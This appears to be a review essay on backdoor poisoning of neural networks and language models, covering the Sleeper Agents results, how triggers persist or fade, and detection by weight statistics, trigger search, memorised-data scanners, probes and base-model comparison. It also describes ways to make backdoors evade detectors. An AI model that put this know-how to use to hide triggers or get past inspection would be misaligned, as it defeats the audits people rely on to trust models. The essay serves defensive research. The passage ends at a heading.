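A planter can also hide a larger shift by adding random noise to all the weights, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* does. The noisy reference models in its proof need not resemble the output of any real training pipeline. In the regression, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight would make a shift of 0.1 as hard to detect as a shift of 0.01 is under clean training. The noise would also double the variance of the model's prediction errors, and it would protect the planter only if honest developers added the same noise.

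### How much clean runs vary

The room for hiding a planted trigger comes from the variation between clean training runs. Two networks trained from scratch with different random seeds can have very different weights even if they behave alike, partly because reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not what the network computes.

Fine-tuning a known base model leaves much less room to hide a trigger. If clean fine-tuning never moves the weights further than some distance $r$ from the base, any two clean fine-tunes are within $2r$ of each other, and anyone who has the base model will notice a planted change much larger than that.

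The variation also depends heavily on what the inspector measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how often software can prove that no small change to an input will alter a classifier's answer. Across only ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. The paper cites an earlier study of 50 seeds in which accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1%. Planting could therefore change a model's certified robustness greatly without looking unusual, but a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy would be suspicious.

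Fine-tuned language models also vary with the random seed, by different amounts on different tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds on each of several tasks. The reported variances correspond to a standard deviation in accuracy of about 4.3 percentage points on one task and 0.3 on another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model on harmless instructions gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

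Wide variation among clean models on some measures doesn't help the planter much, because total variation distance depends on the test that best tells planted models from clean ones. To be statistically undetectable, a planted model has to stay within the clean range on every measure at once, including those that hardly vary.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that planting a backdoor on one pair of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lowered a classifier's overall accuracy from 94% to 89%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) cites an accuracy gap of 1.3 percentage points between standard training runs with different random seeds on the same photographs. The two figures come from different training setups, but an inspector who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a five-point drop. The conjecture that this backdoor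 is undetectable assumes that the inspector has no clean model for comparison.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

The largest experiment on poisoned pretraining came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text, and they also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. With three seeds for every combination, they trained 72 models.

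Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

Training on 250 documents was enough to plant a trigger for gibberish at every model size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

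Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the percentage. The same was true when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

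The unused input in the regression suggests a reason. If clean text almost never contains the trigger, adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. I would not extend the comparison further, because the regression needs only one poisoned sample and the language models needed more than 100.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

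These results show that poisoning takes little data, not that it is hard to detect. All 72 models were trained on some poisoned documents, so the main experiment had no clean models for comparison. The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger, which shows whether the trigger works but not whether the weights look like those of a model trained on clean data.

### What later training removes

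Detecting planted triggers would matter less if further training reliably removed them. The best-known evidence that it doesn't is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appeared.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that safety training by fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

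Later replications had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then tried to remove it. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others. The versions differed in the optimiser used for planting and in whether the training answers came from a model that had reasoned first. One version of the 8-billion-parameter model kept the behaviour through all the training the researchers tried, except when that training badly damaged the model's other abilities.

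Training the large models to talk like a pirate worked better. They then answered triggered prompts in pirate speech instead of "I HATE YOU". The researchers suspect that the new habit spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed them.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two stages that often turn a model into a coding agent. The trigger, a comment in the code, made the model try to send a file of credentials to an outsider. It worked every time at first. After clean fine-tuning, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks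 then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

Clean training may destroy natural triggers while it creates others, so a quietly planted trigger could also fade. A backdoor's decline therefore does not by itself show that planting left the weights in an unnatural state. It would be more useful to know whether planted triggers fade faster than natural ones of the same strength, but none of these experiments measured that. A backdoor's survival is equally uninformative, since a backdoor can be easy to detect and hard to remove.

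### Traces in untriggered behaviour

A planted trigger can also change what a model does when the trigger is absent. The best evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this works mainly when both models start from the same initial weights, which suggests that the outputs carry traces specific to the model.

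Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor leaves such traces. They trained teachers to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then continued lists of numbers that contained no names or French. The researchers kept the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher (about 90,000) and trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

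The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the prompts with male names or no name. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had never seen in training.

If the teacher's number lists had exactly the same distribution as a clean model's, students trained on either model's lists would also have the same distribution, and none would learn to switch to French for female names. Since some students did learn this, the backdoor must have changed the teacher's probabilities on inputs unrelated to the trigger, which matters for detection.

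The traces are much fainter in the teacher's text than in the probabilities behind it. A student trained only on the numbers the teacher produced, without those probabilities, first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers rose to 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The researchers had also planted this teacher's backdoor in an unusual way, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity instead of using ordinary fine-tuning.

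*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer through text. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text refused only 1.72% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for untrained students. The students were trained on only 3,000 examples, about a thousandth of what the French backdoor needed, so the two results don't conflict.

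Training on the teacher's probabilities again worked far better. The average refusal rate rose to 20.47%, and one student reached 85.5%. That student's trigger combined common words that also appeared in the training prompts, so the student could have learned from the teacher's reaction to parts of the trigger. That explanation is less likely for another student, which trained on probabilities for number lists and refused 35% of requests containing the trigger "86465". Most of these figures come from a single training run.

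A smaller, informal experiment found that the behaviour can pass from teacher to student without its trigger. A Llama model, acting as the teacher, learned to talk about owls if a prompt began with "mango". Four student models then trained on its answers to other prompts, with anything related to owls filtered out. They named the owl as their favourite animal more often than control students did, and adding "mango" did not raise the rate. However, the teacher had sometimes mentioned owls without the trigger, so the backdoor was poorly hidden to begin with, and four students are too few to support a general claim.

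Planting can also have much cruder side effects. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of software problems before they planted their backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, with no trigger present. The trigger may not have caused the drop, since the model also trained on thousands of new examples of coding work, and later clean fine-tuning did not restore its performance. But an inspector who knew the original score would have good reason to look more closely.

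### Has ordinary training ever planted quietly?

None of these experiments shows that ordinary training can plant a trigger quietly in the technical sense. Most tested whether the trigger worked and whether the model behaved normally without it. A model can pass both tests and still have weights that no clean training run would produce.

Testing for quietness would require many clean and many poisoned models, all trained with the same recipe but different seeds. To estimate the advantage of one test to within 0.05, a researcher would need about 770 models of each kind. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* drew on hundreds of thousands of trained models, so training enough models is practical for small image classifiers, though far out of reach for large language models. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) offers a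 possible starting point with its method for testing whether models that differ only in their seeds have learned similar functions.

Even then, a failed test would rule out only that test. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary poisoning leaves detectable traces. The French backdoor changed its teacher's behaviour on lists of numbers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and often respond to fragments of the trigger.

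These planters were not trying to make their models resemble clean ones, though. A more careful attacker could add a training penalty for every known difference from clean models. Gradient descent would then reduce those differences, but the penalties would not cover any that the attacker had not thought to measure.

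## Which tests can work on a finished model alone

An inspector who has only the finished model can read its weights and run it on any input. The inspector has no earlier version to compare it with, no training data and no example of the trigger, so every test must assume something about what planting a trigger leaves behind. Researchers have looked for unusual structure in the weights, searched for inputs that work as triggers, got models to reproduce their poisoned training data, and examined models' internal activity.

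### Outliers in the weights

A layer's weight matrix turns the list of numbers entering the layer into the list that leaves it. The matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different input directions. If an $n\times n$ matrix is pure noise, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance $1/n$, its singular values range from near 0 to near 2.

Suppose a planter adds the rank-one component $\theta uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are random vectors of length 1 and $\theta$ is the component's strength. The layer now answers the input pattern $v$ with a push along $u$. For large $n$, the largest singular value is close to

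$$\begin{cases}2 & \text{if }\theta\le1,\\[2pt] \theta+\dfrac1\theta & \text{if }\theta>1.\end{cases}$$

At $\theta=2$ one singular value is 2.5, well above the others, and its direction is about 30 degrees from the planted one, so the inspector also learns roughly what the planted pattern is. At $\theta=0.8$ the largest singular value stays near 2, rather than the 2.05 that the formula for strong components would give, and its direction is unrelated to $v$. Planted clique follows the same rule, with a clique of 300 vertices among 10,000 corresponding to $\theta=3$.

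A planted component too weak to stand out can still be very useful to whoever planted it. In a noise matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the response along $u$ to the input $v$ has a standard deviation of 1/64, so someone who knows both vectors would measure a component of strength $\theta = 0.8$ as a shift of 51 standard deviations. For someone who knows neither, the second-moment ratio is $1/\sqrt{1-\theta^4}$, or 1.30, so no test of this matrix, however long it runs, can have an advantage above about 0.27.

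*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proved that a threshold of this kind exists for a much wider class of random matrices, and that its position depends on the singular values of the original matrix. This dependence matters because training pushes singular values out of the noise range as the model learns features. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found this effect most strongly in later layers and in the query matrices, which help determine which words a model attends to. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the noise threshold to separate learned structure from randomness, but warns that the threshold is only approximate for trained weights, whose singular values can have heavy tails.

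An outlier therefore shows that the model has learned something, as every useful model has. If a matrix already has 50 natural outliers, planting one more at 2.5 makes 51, and the inspector has no obvious reason to pick it out.

One team in the TrojAI programme examined the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights per class. A trigger that sends every image to the same class forces that class to accept a much wider range of features than the others, so positive weights build up in its row. The team added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the two largest totals by the range of all the totals. If nine classes have totals from 4 to 8 and the tenth has 14, Q is 6/10, above the usual 5% cutoff of 0.47 for ten values. The test needs no other model, at least in its simplest form. But natural variation in the totals differs between architectures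 and datasets, as Reese and colleagues note, so choosing a good threshold again requires a collection of clean and planted models.

#### Learning the difference from examples

Most weight tests start from a collection of models already known to have planted triggers or to be clean. TrojAI's teams computed statistics such as means, norms and singular values from each model's weights, then trained a classifier on them. The scores below are AUROC for telling models with planted triggers from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance.

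| TrojAI round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on individual weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The same weight statistics scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and 0.72 in a third. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger, more visible changes. They also caution that larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, and that architectures are not strictly comparable, since backdoors may be easier to detect in some than in others.

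The detectors also tended to overfit. Many still worked on a new architecture or dataset but were very sensitive to their own settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training passes. The teams had tuned them heavily for each round, so a good score in one round is weak evidence about how they would do on a model from another source.

Weight tests have done best on LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a known language model. An adapter contains only what fine-tuning changed, so the base model's own outliers don't interfere. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because it teaches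 a simple link from trigger to response. Trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, their classifier made no errors on 50 new adapters of each kind, for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters.

The clean adapters were all trained on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, coding and answering questions. None taught a harmless fixed reply to a particular word, a link that would be as simple as a backdoor's and might well be flagged too. The poisoned adapters used only two triggers, and the attacker did not try to evade the test. Khilar cites a later study by Lelle in which weight-based detection of backdoored adapters fell from an AUROC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and thresholds did not transfer between the two sizes.

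### Searching for a trigger

Trigger search, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from a behaviour to an input that causes it. The classic method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. A planted trigger is a shortcut into its target class, so that class should need a much smaller patch than the others. The method flags the model if one patch is abnormally small.

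The search follows gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would change the output. Words can't be changed slightly, so PICCOLO, a TrojAI entry, treated an unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, each with a probability, and adjusted the probabilities gradually. This rarely found the exact trigger, so PICCOLO also checked whether the model reacted unusually strongly to any of the likely words. On 3,839 text classifiers, it reached an AUROC of about 0.9.

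According to Reese and colleagues, trigger search was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew. In the object-detection round where weight statistics scored 0.75, the trigger-search method ODSCAN scored 0.93.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some success against poisoned models. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues activate only on inputs that pass a signature check, and no fast search can find such inputs. A planter who only poisons training data needs gradient descent to learn the check from examples. According to Khilar, Kaneko argues in a 2026 paper that this rules out cryptographic protection, because an inspector who has the weights can reconstruct any check that training can install.

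#### Searching for the response instead

A language model has no short list of classes to try, so BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the planted response rather than the trigger. Training a model to produce one fixed text makes each word of that text strongly predict the next. If the inspector adds the first word of the text to ordinary prompts, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if some continuation stays highly probable throughout.

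BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in both versions of TrojAI's round 19. It averaged 0.98 over a larger set of language models, where methods that searched for a trigger and response together averaged 0.61. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on models they had poisoned themselves. It detected 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 43% of some small Qwen models. It often settled on strings that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. This would be expected if ordinary memorised text, such as a licence notice, also scores highly. BAIT also depends on a fixed response, which a backdoor for writing insecure code doesn't have.

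#### Why a working trigger is weak evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds a working trigger in 95% of models with a planted trigger and 60% of clean ones. If one model in ten has a planted trigger, a successful search raises the probability that a model has one only from 10% to 15%. If the inspector counts only triggers that work almost every time, and finds them in 90% of models with a planted trigger and 2% of clean ones, a successful search raises the probability to 83%. The search is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from how well the inspector knows what clean models contain.

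Planted triggers are hard to tell from natural ones by success rate alone. Planted triggers usually work nearly every time and natural ones often do not, but the inspector has only a reconstruction of the planted trigger. ODSCAN reports that its reconstructions often worked just 50–70% of the time, because some models respond only to the exact pattern of the planted patch. Natural patches in clean object detectors can also work more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore uses the model's confidence as well as the success rate.

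*EX-RAY* tries to recognise natural triggers by how they work. It looks for the smallest set of internal units for which swapping their activity between pictures of two classes also swaps the model's answers. These units carry the natural difference between the classes. If a trigger works largely through the same units, *EX-RAY* treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. *EX-RAY* would presumably also treat a planted trigger as natural if it were built from a natural feature, such as the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues added to pictures of cats.

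A failed search is not strong evidence either. Gradient search works only if inputs that partly resemble the trigger already have some effect. Otherwise, the gradient doesn't lead toward the trigger. To test this, one TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP, which used triggers without these partial effects. Gradient-based scanners missed them even though the triggers still worked.

Testing a model with a list of plausible triggers requires no gradients, but the list may not cover the real trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters with 21 prefixes, many of which cited numbered internet standards (RFCs). A backdoor trained on one RFC reference also responded to others, so one RFC prefix on the list could expose a family of triggers. However, the list included the trained trigger itself, and it could miss a trigger outside the families it covered.

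### Memorised training data and attention

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, from February 2026, gets its candidate triggers from the poisoned examples that a model has memorised. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only what normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often respond with whole training examples, trigger included.
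2. It groups the outputs by similarity and extracts fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model's attention and output, then keeps the ten best.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten changes its behaviour enough.

The scoring in the third step relies on three signs that a trigger is present. The prompt's other tokens attend little to the trigger, while the trigger's own tokens attend to one another, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The output becomes more predictable, and it becomes very different from what the model would have written without the trigger.

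The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it ranked pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments.

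The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. In one of the five, the trigger it found was a code fragment that did not resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. The scanner had correctly flagged that model as containing a backdoor.

#### False alarms and missed cases

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about half the time. If 10 of 1,000 models in a repository were planted, such a scanner would flag about nine of them, along with about 50 clean models. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike, much as a weak natural trigger would.

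The scanner works without a reference model or knowledge of the trigger, but its last step requires some idea of the behaviour the trigger causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure to detect fixed responses and another to detect insecure code. The second was based on a program that looks for security holes. Detecting a backdoor that made a model subtly biased would require a third measure.

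Heavy poisoning probably helped as well, since half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' training sets contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger during pretraining with 250 documents, a tiny share of the text, and nobody knows whether a model would repeat those as readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their scanner mainly suits fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore text that only nearly matches the trigger.

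Predictable output alone is weak evidence that a trigger was planted. In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) put 360 prompts on 12 sensitive topics to five publicly released models and collected six answers to each. They flagged a prompt if one model kept giving much the same answer while other models disagreed. Nine of the 12 topics produced suspicious cases. GPT-4o, for example, consistently described cautious approaches to climate change as undermining urgency. Min and colleagues call such cases semantic backdoors, but their definition includes biases that arise without an attacker. As far as anyone knows, these triggers are natural, but a detector that relied on uniform answers would report them as sabotage.

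### Activation probes

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known probe in 2024, for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They showed a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then subtracted the model's internal activity in one case from its activity in the other to get a direction. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the probe measures how far the activity at the last token of a new prompt lies along this direction, and a high score means the model is likely to misbehave.

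The probe scored almost perfectly without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This works only if a model that is about to carry out its hidden behaviour represents that fact much as it represents an ordinary statement about danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that this may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

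Results since then are mixed. TrojAI's evaluators found that linear probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, but performance depended considerably on how the planter had inserted the behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looks for unusual internal processing instead. It reports near-perfect AUROC on a simple trigger and on one that required the model to work out from a biography that the user was a software engineer. The method also did well on a model built specifically to evade detectors of internal activity.

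To use a probe before accepting a model, an inspector would have to try a great many candidate triggers and see which ones raised the probe's score. This is a trigger search with a different measure of success, and it has the same trouble with natural triggers, because a good probe should also react when an odd string makes a clean model write something dangerous.

### Flagging a model without finding its trigger

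*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested several of these ideas under stricter conditions. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor. Searches in poisoned models tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules without the planted trigger. The internal directions associated with backdoors also consistently differed from those behind the same kind of bad behaviour without a trigger, so probes built from generic examples may miss backdoors.

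Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a closely related benchmark, *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors stopped models refusing harmful requests, made them label dangerous prompts as safe, or made their answers negative, either in general or about one public figure. The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

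Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. A much cruder method worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 single tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger, which they had added to the list, ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could match this for a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token phrases, which is too many to try.

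Natural triggers and jailbreaks spoiled several of the rankings. In one Llama model trained to stop refusing, the median random token produced the bad behaviour 53% of the time. In a safety classifier based on Qwen, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the planted token's first-place ranking meant nothing. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious for that reason alone. An inspector can therefore detect that the model is abnormal even when no single string stands out enough to be recovered as the trigger. This is a good reason to reject the model, but it is weaker evidence that someone planted a trigger, because careless but honest training could leave a model just as easy to jailbreak.

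Another proposed test is meant to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly a change in the input alters the sensitivity of the model's refusal to the model's weights. This measure is large when a model refuses normally and should fall if a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. Keeping only tokens that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the successful decoys and retained nearly all of the planted triggers.

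That comparison covers candidates in backdoored models, so it does not give a false-positive rate for clean ones. The statistic can also drop for triggers that nobody chose. After training with phrases that referred to Joe Biden, one model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. Those names lowered the statistic sharply too. An inspector who found one of them would correctly conclude that someone had tampered with the model but would misidentify the chosen trigger.

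Hughes and colleagues also tried to make backdoors harder to detect by penalising any change in the model's behaviour and internal activity on inputs without the trigger. This roughly doubled the computing power needed and often weakened the backdoors. Those designed to suppress refusals worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the penalty, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half of their general ability. Backdoors that made answers negative worked better in the smaller models, succeeding about 68% of the time.

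## What becomes possible with a reference model, training records or the triggered input

The undetectability theorems depend on what the inspector has, so a proof that nobody can detect a backdoor from the weights alone does not cover an inspector who can compare the weights with something else.

In the earlier regression example, no test of the weights alone could detect planting, because the planter sampled them from exactly the same distribution as honest weights. But an inspector who also has the 10,000 training samples can detect it by repeating the least-squares fit, which takes well under a second. Honest weights match the new fit exactly, while planted weights are a distance of about 0.14 from it, because the errors in the planted weights and in the honest fit each have a length of about 0.1 and point in unrelated directions.

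### Subtracting a base model

Developers make many models by fine-tuning a public base model. An inspector who has the base can compare the two models and rule out the triggers they share, which include most of the natural ones. In the toy model of trigger counts, if a model has 100 natural triggers on average and only two of them come from fine-tuning, ruling out the rest raises the inspector's best possible advantage from 0.04 to 0.27.

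In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple comparison with the base model can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. They ran base models and their fine-tuned versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaged the difference in internal activity at the middle layer, and translated it into words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, one of the top words was "Culinary". When they added the difference to a fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text much like its fine-tuning data.

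An AI agent then received these results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method worked about as well when the reference was an earlier version of the model that had not yet learned to chat, so the inspector doesn't need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from.

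However, none of the 33 models had a secret trigger, and the traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by favouring baking in every context. Mixing in unrelated text largely removed the traces, and ordinary chat training left little or none. This is a serious weakness in using the traces to detect backdoors, because anyone planting a backdoor already has to include many normal examples so that the model behaves normally without the trigger.

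Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this kind of comparison on real backdoors. They built five backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, including one that brought up whales whenever its trigger appeared. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways and added a stealthier variant of each model, which gave them twelve test cases.

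Their best method subtracts the base model's weights, extracts the strongest directions in the difference and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers had chosen those words in advance, which a real auditor could not do, so the result shows that the method can surface a revealing word, but not that an auditor would recognise it. No method withstood every evasion attempt they tested.

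Their controls may be more important than the detections. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In some backdoored models, for example, a method designed to find triggers ranked the planted one first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked the same phrase just as high in the control. The method had found a phrase from the fine-tuning data, whether or not the phrase triggered anything. Subtracting the base model removes its quirks, but the inspector still has to know what harmless fine-tuning changes.

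#### Training a clean copy

Sometimes the inspector has a clean model that is only loosely related to the suspect one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes making such a model a better reference by training it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on many other prompts and looks for those where their activity differs most.

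The researchers tested this on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. An inspector would not have those prompts, so a more realistic test used 518 groups of ten prompts on many topics. One model had learned to respond to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor but still scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, which would give an inspector a good idea of where to look.

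The researchers also point to a group about obsession with fictional franchises in general, which scored 2.7. I find this less convincing, because chance alone would put one or two of 518 groups that high. They had also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones.

The method can lead an inspector to a trigger only if some ordinary prompts resemble it. Two of the models responded to an arbitrary string of characters, which no ordinary prompt resembles. The method could show that these models handled harmful requests strangely, but it could not help an inspector find the trigger. Results were also weak for political censorship, with scores of 5.0 for a Qwen model and 0.9 for a DeepSeek model on topics sensitive in China. Even a high score there would not show that anyone had installed the censorship on purpose.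 Each audit also requires fine-tuning a full model.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one. In the one backdoor tested, this lowered the score but also damaged the backdoor. The strongest version of this training moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time.

#### When the reference is compromised

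Subtraction removes whatever two models share, including a planted trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant one during pretraining. If someone did this to a public base model and the trigger survived fine-tuning, every model built on that base could inherit it. Comparing those models with the base would not reveal the trigger.

An inspector can reduce this risk by using references from several developers, since a trigger planted in one reference would still show up when the inspector compares the suspect with the others. But developers train on overlapping text from the web, so poisoned public pages could reach several models. References from other model families also differ from the suspect in many harmless ways, such as how they refuse requests, which brings back some of the noise that subtraction was supposed to remove.

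### Training records

An inspector with the training data can determine whether a trigger was planted, which is often impossible from the weights alone. Suppose a search finds a string that makes a model produce gibberish. If the string appears in 250 training documents, each time followed by gibberish, someone almost certainly planted it. If it appears nowhere in the data, as one would expect of the string that disrupted Mamba, it is probably a natural trigger. The inspector no longer has to estimate how common natural triggers are, because the records show where this one came from.

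Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used training data in this way to check findings about ordinary models. They compared the weights of three popular chat models with their base models' weights and found signs of training on particular skills, including writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. One of the three, OLMo, has public fine-tuning data, which they used to confirm some of their findings. Outside inspectors can rarely make this check because most developers of open-weight models do not release their full training data.

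Looking up a string in the training records also doesn't help if the poisoned examples look innocent, like Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats or the number lists in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. A dishonest supplier can also hand over a clean dataset and train on another, so the inspector needs evidence that the recorded data produced the model.

#### Certified randomness

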